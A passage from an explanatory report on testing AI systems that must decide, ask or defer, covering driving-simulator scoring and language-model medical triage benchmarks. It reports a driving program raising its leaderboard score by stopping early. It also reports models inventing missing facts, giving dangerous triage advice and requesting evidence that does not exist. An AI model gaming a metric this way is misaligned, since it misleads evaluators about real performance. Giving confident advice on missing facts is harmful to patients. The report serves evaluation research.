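| Loss from errors | 4,000 | 1,050 |
| Loss from deferrals | 0 | 1,500 |
| Total loss | 4,000 | 2,550 |

B is better with these loss values. If each deferral has a loss of *d*, B's total is 1,050 + 300*d*. The ranking reverses when *d* is above about 9.8, because B's total then exceeds 4,000.

The loss assigned to each deferral has to include mistakes by the people who receive the case. If the loss of 5 covers only their time and they get 10% of the deferred cases wrong, they add 30 errors and a loss of 1,500. B's total rises to 4,050, slightly more than A's.

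The comparison also leaves out how A would perform if it deferred its least confident cases. Testers can find out by ranking A's decisions by confidence and varying the cutoff below which A defers.

| Cases A decides | Errors | Share of decided cases | Share of all cases | Total loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 4,000 |
| 900 | 50 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 3,000 |
| 800 | 28 | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2,400 |
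| 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 2,200 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2,750 |

When A decides 700 cases and defers the rest, it makes fewer errors than B and has a lower total loss. B's advantage came from deferring cases, which A's designers could copy by adding a cutoff. If A decides fewer than 700, its error rates keep falling but its total loss rises, because it defers cases that it would usually get right. This agrees with Chow's rule, which for these losses is to defer cases with more than a 10% chance of error.

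*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines the *selective risk* as the share of decided cases that the system gets wrong, and the *generalized risk* as the share of all cases that it decides wrongly. A patient can use the selective risk to judge how far to trust a diagnosis that the system has already given. Researchers often compare systems by averaging the selective risk over every confidence cutoff, but this gives too much weight to confident errors. If a system's most confident decision is wrong, its selective risk is 100% when it decides only that case, and the error still counts at every other cutoff. Averaging the generalized risk instead avoids this problem, and it changed the ranking of methods on five of the six datasets tested.

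*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which applies the method to cervical screening, warns that pooling the results of five separately calibrated models can give a noticeably different figure from the average of their individual curves.

A car that defers or waits still has to act when it reaches the hazard. CREST made wrong decisions in 4.7% of cases, compared with 7.2% for a version that was never allowed to wait. The full effect of waiting depended on what vehicles did if they were still unsure on arrival.

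| What an unsure vehicle does | Missed hazards per 1,000 encounters | Needless detours per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never allowed to be unsure | 100.1 | 94.8 |
| Keeps its route | 136.9 | 65.9 |
| Acts on its best guess | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Assumes the hazard is real | 84.5 | 123.2 |

With the "keeps its route" policy, CREST had a lower error rate than the version that always decides, but it missed over a third more hazards. Assuming the hazard is real results in 11.6 fewer missed hazards than guessing but 42.2 more detours, so it is better only if a missed hazard is at least 3.6 times as bad as a detour.

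### How stopping can raise a score

Researchers compare driving programs on a public leaderboard that uses CARLA, a driving simulator. Its main score multiplied the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, and each collision or other infraction made that factor smaller. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that a poor driver could improve its score by giving up early:

Expected score = 100 × *x* × *I*^(*Lx*)

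Here *x* is the share of the route driven, *L* is its length in kilometres, and *I* is the average factor by which infractions multiply the score in each kilometre. The score is highest at *x* = −1 / (*L* ln *I*). For their program, with *L* about 10.3 and *I* about 0.43, that meant stopping after 11.5% of the route. In a town it had not trained on, the program completed half the route on average and scored 1.08. When the researchers made it stop early, it completed 11% and scored 3.73.

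The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard said that such strategies went against its spirit, and they changed the formula. According to *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is now 1 / (1 + the weighted number of infractions). If infractions occur at a steady rate, driving farther always raises the score. But a car can still gain by stopping before a difficult stretch. A car that drives half the route without infractions and then stops scores 50. If it continues and commits infractions with a weighted total of 2 in the second half, it scores only 33.

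A system's score also depends on how the test treats slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that one program scored 65.89 when slow driving reduced the main score and 73.86 under rules that measured speed separately and relaxed the time limit.

A better defence is to give no credit to a policy that ignores the situation. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one small change turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. For the car, a pair could be the same dip in clear air and in fog.

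Testers who don't have matched pairs can report separate rates. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends three: the share of hazardous cases in which the system stops, the share of safe cases in which it finishes the task, and the share of stops for which it names the specific problem.

### What a clean record proves

If a system has a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

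(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Three hundred runs without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%. Testers would need about 300,000 such runs to support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of completing 313 runs without a failure.

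One failure raises the number of runs needed to support a 1% failure-rate limit from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, and suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but testers who recalculate the bound after every run and stop at the first pass give the system many chances to pass by luck.

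*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next case will produce a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. With high probability, the bound stays valid throughout the test, so testers can check it repeatedly and stop as soon as it falls below their threshold. They still have to limit known kinds of failure separately, because the bound covers only new ones.

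All these calculations require runs that are independent and typical of real use. Repeating ten scenes 30 times each does not produce 300 independent runs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of conditions in operation.

### Choosing the worst subgroup after seeing the results

Suppose a car has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 20 conditions, and testers run each condition 50 times. There is about a 54% chance that at least one condition will show six or more failures, a rate of at least 12%. Someone who looks through the results and reports that condition as a weakness is probably mistaking chance for a real problem. The same problem affects a company that tries several designs and announces the best score.

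Testers should search one set of cases for weaknesses and confirm what they find on another. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fixed procedure for this. Testers divide the tasks into a discovery set and a confirmation set, keeping repeated runs of the same task in the same set. On the discovery set, they choose the best design and look for a type of task on which its advantage shrinks. They may define that type only by features known before the run, such as the tools a task requires. They then repeat the comparison on the confirmation set without changing either choice.

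Xu and colleagues applied this to 80 tasks for language-model agents, with 40 in the discovery set and 40 in the confirmation set. They compared three ways of organising an agent and ran each twice on every task, making 480 runs. With the model Qwen3-8B, adding a planning step and a checking step raised the success rate on the discovery set by 3.75 percentage points, or just three more successes in 80 runs. On the confirmation set, the gain fell to zero. With a second model, the design chosen on the discovery set beat the basic one by 2.5 points on the confirmation set, too little to confirm a benefit.

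Each planned claim in the procedure ends with one of five results.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The new tasks support the claim |
| Not confirmed | The checks pass, but the evidence is too weak to support the claim |
| Failed discovery | No type of task meets the rules set in advance |
| Failed feasibility | The confirmation set has too few suitable tasks or fails another check |
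| Abstained | The description of the weak spot changes too much when the discovery data change slightly |

The procedure confirmed none of the ten planned claims for either model. The designs being compared may still differ in quality, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 40 confirmation tasks gave them little power to detect useful differences. When they planted a weakness in a simulation with 200 independent groups of results, the procedure found and confirmed it only 64.6% of the time. A safety tester who suspects a real weakness should therefore collect more cases if the result is unconfirmed.

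### Including people in the measured system

If a car relies on an operator, testers also have to measure what the operator does when the car's information is wrong. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stress test for this and applies it to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants.

In a chess study, the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 decisions. Participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Liu divides each later score by the earlier one and takes the average:

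(0.208 / 0.696 + 0.328 / 0.696) / 2 = 0.385

Participants kept about 39% of their earlier performance. The quality of the moves they chose before seeing the advice did not fall as much, so most of the loss came from following bad advice. Among participants whose starting score was high enough to measure recovery, only 8.3% returned to at least 90% of that score by the end.

Testers should record a person's judgement both before and after they see the advice. In a study of skin images, dermatology professionals given misleading advice were right in 51.0% of cases before they saw it and 43.9% afterwards. Judging by the final score alone, the advice would seem to have caused every error, although nearly half of the initial answers were already wrong.

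People can also score well when the advice is bad by ignoring all advice. In a study of art judgements, participants who were right more often when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore recommends reporting performance under both good and bad advice. Training people to judge their own ability may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial improved participants' assessments of their own performance but not their answers when the AI misled them.

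Liu examined this existing data while developing the method, so the results show that the measures can work but not how a robotaxi operator would perform. To test that, testers could give robotaxi operators a misleading depth estimate and measure how often they correct it, how long they take, and whether they still accept good estimates afterwards.

### From test results to permitted conditions

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It includes the test results, the assumptions behind them and the limits on where people may use the system.

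Before testing, developers have to define "acceptably safe". *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how to do this under the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. Developers choose a benchmark, such as accident statistics or an established system, derive an acceptance criterion from it, and turn that criterion into test targets with pass and fail limits.

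The criterion applies to *residual risk*. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), citing the US standards agency NIST, describes this as the risk left after measures to reduce it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge this risk acceptable for each hazard and overall. For automated vehicles, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates residual risk by multiplying how often each situation occurs by the probability and severity of a crash, then adding the results over the operational design domain.

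Suppose the criterion for the car is at most one dangerous failure in 10,000 approaches to water (0.01%), and no dangerous failures occur in the test runs.

| Visibility | Share of approaches | Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Contribution to the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Over 500 m | 90% | 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.0045% |
| 100 to 500 m | 9% | 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.0045% |
| Under 100 m | 1% | 300 | 1% | 0.0100% |
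| Total | 100% | | | 0.0190% |

The car has never failed, but the total is nearly twice the limit because it has too few runs in dense fog. The developer could exclude visibility below 100 metres, which lowers the total to about 0.009%, or complete 3,000 runs in that range without a failure, which lowers it to 0.01%. A cautious assessor would ask for more runs in either case, because three separate 95% bounds are all correct only about 86% of the time.

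If the developer excludes dense fog, the safety case also needs evidence that the car can detect the fog and reach a safe place to stop. It needs a second criterion to cover needless stops. If the car relies on operators, the permitted conditions should limit the wait for an operator's answer to the longest wait tested, and the company should withdraw cars when waits exceed that limit.

### What should trigger a retest

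A safety case no longer holds when one of its assumptions changes. The developer should therefore repeat the relevant tests after changing the software, a sensor, the action set or the way the system alerts people. Removing radar from a car, for example, invalidates any result that relied on radar to check the cameras. The same applies to changes outside the car, such as expanding to a city with different flood patterns or running more cars with the same number of operators.

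Failures on the road can also trigger a retest. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 approaches to water a month. If the true failure rate is no higher than the 0.01% limit, dangerous failures should average at most one a month, and four or more would occur in fewer than 2% of months. Four in one month would be strong evidence that the car no longer meets the criterion. The company should still investigate every failure, because a single one may reveal a hazard that the tests left out. Until it retests the car, it can withdraw permission for the affected condition and keep operating in the others.

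## How language models perform on incomplete cases

Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, has the most developed tests of how a program handles missing facts. A language model that triages patients needs to recognise when a decisive fact is missing, ask for it, and make a better decision once it has the answer. A model can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

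### Why a complete written case is easier

Suppose a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The chatbot suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that exam-style tests don't check whether a model would ask about the onset. In a written case, a doctor has already asked and recorded the answer, so the model only has to recognise what it means.

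A patient who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. In an example with invented numbers, 1% of people with a new headache have a brain bleed, and the pain starts suddenly in 90% of bleeds and 5% of other headaches. If a nurse asks about sudden onset and the patient says no, the probability of a bleed falls to about 0.1%. If nobody asks, and only 30% of patients with sudden pain would mention it unprompted, the patient's silence lowers the probability only to about 0.7%. A model that treats the unasked question as a "no" would therefore underestimate the risk in this example by a factor of seven.

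In a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios from prepared descriptions. The figure fell below 34.5% when participants described the problem in conversation. Participants with a model did no better than a control group without one. The models were only part of the cause, because they often named the right condition during a conversation but participants did not include it in their final decision.

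### Recognising that a question has no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, more general test of whether models recognise when information is missing. The researchers gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that the models could not properly answer. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For some maths and science questions, the researchers deleted the background and kept only the final question. They counted a response as abstaining if it stated that the model did not know, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

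Language models abstained, or declined to answer, on nearly all of one set of questions with no known answer. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with incomplete information, they abstained in almost none of the cases where they should have. Larger versions of Llama did only slightly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing facts.

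Some of these models expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Part of the problem may therefore be that models don't act on gaps they have already detected. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, so a low score partly reflects their default behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions alone will teach models to reason about uncertainty.

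Another language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and 88% of its labels were correct in a sample that people checked. An error rate of 12% could change the order of models with similar scores, but is unlikely to explain the near-zero result on MediQ. The published scores cover GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models of that generation, which newer ones have replaced. The evidence on newer models comes from medical tests with different questions and scoring, so the results are not directly comparable.

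### The headache simulations

Sivanathan and colleagues also describe a test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. They say models "maintained confidence even where incorrect" as histories grew sparser. The original study, a preprint by Auger and Scott (2026) titled *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, reports more specific findings.

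Auger and Scott simulated patients who each had one of 33 headache and facial pain disorders, with roughly equal numbers of each. A scripted doctor's questions covered 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of 40 clinical features, and a language model wrote the patient's replies. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read the finished transcripts, listed possible diagnoses and decided whether the patient needed a CT scan, an MRI scan or a lumbar puncture, which takes a sample of spinal fluid. For each test, they could also answer that it was "inappropriate to decide".

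| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listed the correct diagnosis, full history | 97.5% | 84.9% |
| Declined to decide on an investigation, full history | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Declined to decide, 20% of the history | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed, full history | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Average number listed, 20% of the history | 5.27 | 5.26 |

These figures show how often the models declined to decide, which is not a direct measure of their confidence. Both models declined at least twice as often when given only a fifth of the history, so "maintained confidence" overstates the finding. The increase was still small considering how much history was missing, and neither model listed more possible diagnoses to allow for the greater uncertainty.

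How often the models should decline to answer is also unknown, because a patient may need a scan regardless of the missing facts. The clearest evidence therefore comes from cases where the missing fact determines the decision. In suspected subarachnoid haemorrhage, the need for a lumbar puncture depends on whether 12 hours have passed since the headache began. When the transcript did not say when the headache began, both models still tended to answer yes or no.

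Some of the resulting advice was dangerous. Auger and Scott report that both models advised against every lumbar puncture in the subarachnoid haemorrhage cases with incomplete histories. GPT-5-mini recommended self-care or routine follow-up in up to 54.8% of emergencies that threatened the patient's life or sight.

The models could not ask the patients questions, so these results measure how well they identified missing information and made decisions without it. The sparse and full histories came from different simulated patients, which makes the comparison less precise than if each patient had been tested with both. Every disorder was equally represented, which provided enough rare emergencies to study but means the overall error rates don't apply to an ordinary clinic.

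### Choosing whether to ask

In *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), "triage" means reading a report of a hospital incident and deciding whether Minnesota law requires the hospital to report it, not judging how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers withheld facts that determined the answer in 1,362 of the 5,074 cases. Before deciding, fifteen models could question a program that held the missing facts. The table shows six of these models.

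| Model | Asked nothing when facts were missing | Score for asking about the right fact (out of 100) | Correct verdict with facts missing | Correct verdict on complete reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 77.4 | 92.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 77.3 | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 77.6 | 89.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1% | 71.6 | 67.9% | 88.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 24.6 | 43.8% | 57.5% |
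| MedGemma 27B | 99.7% | Too few questions | 38.0% | 60.3% |

The leading commercial models usually recognized that information was missing, asked about the right fact and reached the right verdict. GPT-OSS-120B asked no questions in more than three-quarters of the cases, but those it did ask were useful. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, and two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, another medical model, almost never asked. Han and colleagues suggest that medical training may reward confident single answers.

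Llama-3.1-8B asked questions often but was poor at choosing which reports to ask about. If the test counts any question as detecting a gap, the model's scores imply that only about a third of the reports it asked about had a fact missing, compared with about 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking about every report would have given a share of 27%. A test that only counted questions would have given the two models almost equal scores.

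Two patient-safety experts checked 30 of the cases with missing facts and agreed that in 29 the report did not contain enough information to decide the verdict. The gaps were therefore real, but they were simpler than those in a working hospital. The researchers knew exactly which facts they had removed, and the program answered immediately, whereas a real investigator might search several records and find that nobody wrote the fact down. GPT-5.2 also acted as the information source and judged some of the answers, so its mistakes could affect any model's score.

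Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, added the option of deferring to a clinician. They made four versions of each of 50 synthetic patient cases, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence, which gave 200 matched situations. The models were not told how much was hidden, and could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or defer.

| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
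| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. If a hospital replaced one model with another, far more or far fewer cases could therefore reach its doctors. The dataset gives the correct diagnosis but not whether a model should have asked or deferred, so the disagreement does not show which model chose well.

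Qwen requested more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all that was available, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. These requests were useless in this test, but the patient's record alone did not show that nothing more was available, and a real doctor might have ordered another test.

Yang and Wu told all three models that they were evaluating a synthetic benchmark and not providing patient care, which may have made them less cautious. They also switched off GPT's extended reasoning but left the other two models on their providers' default settings, so some of the disagreement may come from this difference in settings.

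### What models ask about

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, studied what eleven models asked simulated patients based on real emergency department records. Each model began with information such as the patient's vital signs and could ask up to ten questions about symptoms, medicines and medical history.

In a separate test, the same models read finished conversations and assigned each an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The last column of the table shows how well these levels agreed with the hospital record, measured by weighted kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, with larger errors penalised more heavily.

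| Model | Facts learned after 2 questions | After 6 | After 10 | Agreement on urgency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 19.7% | 53.9% | 68.0% | 0.052 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 19.8% | 53.9% | 67.7% | 0.124 |
| GPT-5.6 | 19.3% | 53.7% | 66.1% | 0.400 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.4% | 53.9% | 63.9% | 0.517 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18.9% | 52.7% | 58.1% | 0.404 |

The models gathered almost the same amount of information from their first six questions. Most of their questions were about the main complaint, symptom details, and pain. They differed after covering the obvious topics. GPT-5.6, GLM-4.7-Flash and MedGemma asked more open-ended follow-up questions, which let patients mention things the models had not asked about.

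The share of facts learned is an imperfect measure of good questioning because it gives every fact the same weight. The records contained an average of seven facts about each patient's medicines but only one or two about the main complaint. A model could therefore raise its score by asking for a complete list of medicines, even if none of them affected how urgently the patient needed care.

MedGemma's result in ELICITED contrasts with its result in PSEBench, where it almost never asked questions. The model versions and tasks differ. In ELICITED, the model's role was to interview the patient, while in PSEBench it had to decide whether to ask anything. Forming useful questions and deciding to ask them may be separate abilities. If so, developers could improve some models simply by requiring them to ask questions before answering.

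### Making a better decision with the answers

GLM-4.7-Flash gathered the most facts in ELICITED but was the worst of the 11 models at assigning urgency. Claude Fable 5 was the best at assigning urgency but only average at gathering facts. A hospital could use one model to gather facts and another to assign urgency, though Zhu and colleagues did not test such a pair.

Yang and Wu tested directly whether a model's choice of question improved its decision. In 105 situations where Qwen requested a fact, they compared the effect of that fact with the effect of one drawn at random from the same patient's hidden evidence.

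| After one more fact | Qwen's choice | Random choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen appeared more willing to give a diagnosis when it had the fact it had chosen, but its diagnoses were no more accurate. It diagnosed six more of the 105 cases correctly, which could easily be due to chance. The two facts were different in 81 of the pairs, and among these Qwen's choice led to a better outcome in 16 and a worse one in 16. Each model could ask only one question, so a longer interview might have shown a benefit.

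The extra options did not clearly make Qwen safer either. When it could only decide or abstain, it made 32 wrong diagnoses in the 200 situations and left 63 undecided. When it could also ask, it made 30 wrong diagnoses and left 92 undecided, and its correct diagnoses fell from 105 to 78. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis is more than about 14 times as bad as an undecided case. In 25 of the 92 undecided cases, Qwen asked for evidence that did not exist, so the patient did not get a diagnosis or see a doctor.

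In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined how six models assign urgency levels as a patient's answers accumulate. The models rated 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations and 50 written by clinicians. On the complete hospital records that the simulated conversations were based on, agreement ranged from 0.592 for GPT-5.5 to 0.701 for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model did worse on the conversations, even after reading them in full.

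The researchers stopped each conversation at five points, the first after the four turns in which the patient states the main complaint. Agreement barely improved after that, and sometimes fell. They then changed the evidence:

- Removing the opening turns changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first stopping point, and the effect lasted through the conversation.
- Moving those turns to the end had the same effect until the models reached them, when agreement returned to normal.
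- Removing parts of the later conversation made almost no difference.
- Shuffling the order of the exchanges changed the results for every model.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. Anchoring usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first, but the models recovered when the complaint came last. The complaint's content seems to matter more than its position, although the shuffled conversations show that order has some effect. Relying heavily on the complaint is partly reasonable, because the first steps of the urgency scale depend mainly on it and the initial vital signs.

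The stronger evidence of a fault is that the four freely available models gave less accurate probabilities as they read more. By the last stopping point, the probability they gave to the correct level had typically fallen to between a half and a sixth of its value at the first. The later turns did contain useful information. The two commercial models, Claude and GPT, identified more warning signs in the most urgent cases than in the least urgent ones. In ELICITED, a simple statistical program also became more accurate as it received more facts from the patients. It reached 59% after ten questions, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common level.

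Different prompts did not solve the problem. Srirag and colleagues tried extended reasoning, a step-by-step plan, and a majority vote over five answers. Two small models improved slightly with one of these methods, but the other four models did worse with all three. The models also had to reply with a single level, and a fixed answer format can lower scores, as it did in the tests of multiple-choice triage.

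### Comparison with clinicians

In one test, Srirag and colleagues let the models choose at each stopping point whether to assign a level or wait for more of the conversation. Three expert clinicians did the same with 50 of the simulated conversations. Most models assigned a level a quarter of the way or halfway through the part after the complaint, while the clinicians tended to wait longer.

| | Agreement with the correct level |
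|---|---:|
| Lowest-scoring clinician | 0.887 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.215 |

The clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to assign the right level, so gaps in the simulation cannot explain the models' poor results. The models' agreement hardly improved when they read to the end, so waiting longer would probably not have helped them much. Their main problem in this test was using the evidence poorly, and committing to a level early was a lesser one.

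Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency department cases. The model worked from notes that clinicians had already written and organised, as did the models in Srirag's test when they read complete records.

Correct answers taken from hospital records are also less certain. Zhu and colleagues cite a review of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% met the researchers' definition of a wrongly assigned urgency level. A model that disagrees with the record in ELICITED may therefore sometimes be right. This is less of a concern in Srirag's comparison, because three clinicians independently assigned levels close to the recorded ones.

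### Simulated patients and real ones

Most of these tests use simulated patients so that researchers know what information is missing and can repeat the same case with another model. Simulated patients answer from a fixed record, while real patients may forget, misunderstand the question or play down a symptom. Tests with simulated patients can therefore overstate how well asking questions would work in a clinic.

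Patients can also give false information, so a model that asks good questions still needs to judge whether the answers are believable. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of 10,932 medical questions in which average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible falsehood. Search agents had similar trouble with false documents.

Trials of language models with real patients are rare. A review cited by Sivanathan and colleagues found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025. Some studies of real patients also exclude the cases most relevant to this report. In one, a diagnostic chatbot interviewed 100 urgent-care patients, but clinic staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care.

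### Evidence of improvement

Newer models are better at detecting some gaps. In PSEBench, GPT-5 produced no questions in 26.2% of the cases with missing facts, compared with 16.0% for its successor, GPT-5.5. The difference was much larger in 257 cases where the facts were complete but the law was ambiguous. GPT-5 correctly classified 7.8% of these as uncertain, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 still classified about a third of them as reportable.

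Some models have also improved at expressing doubt. In ELICITED, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they gave a very urgent patient one of the two least urgent levels than when they were right. Most of the other models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. A hospital could use the drop in confidence to send doubtful cases to a nurse, but it would need another safeguard for confident errors. GPT-5.6 underestimated the urgency of 37.3% of patients and Claude Fable 5 of 41.3%, though many of these errors were by a single level. Both models already have successors, whose results may differ.

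Better procedures can improve performance, as can better models. MediQ found that simply prompting a model to ask more questions could lower its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. But Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which chatbots that interviewed users systematically before diagnosing did better than chatbots that let the user lead. The interviewing chatbots' lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who worked from the same conversations. However, the clinicians could not ask their own questions. The study also concerned everyday symptoms, so it provides little evidence about whether such an interview would catch a rare emergency.
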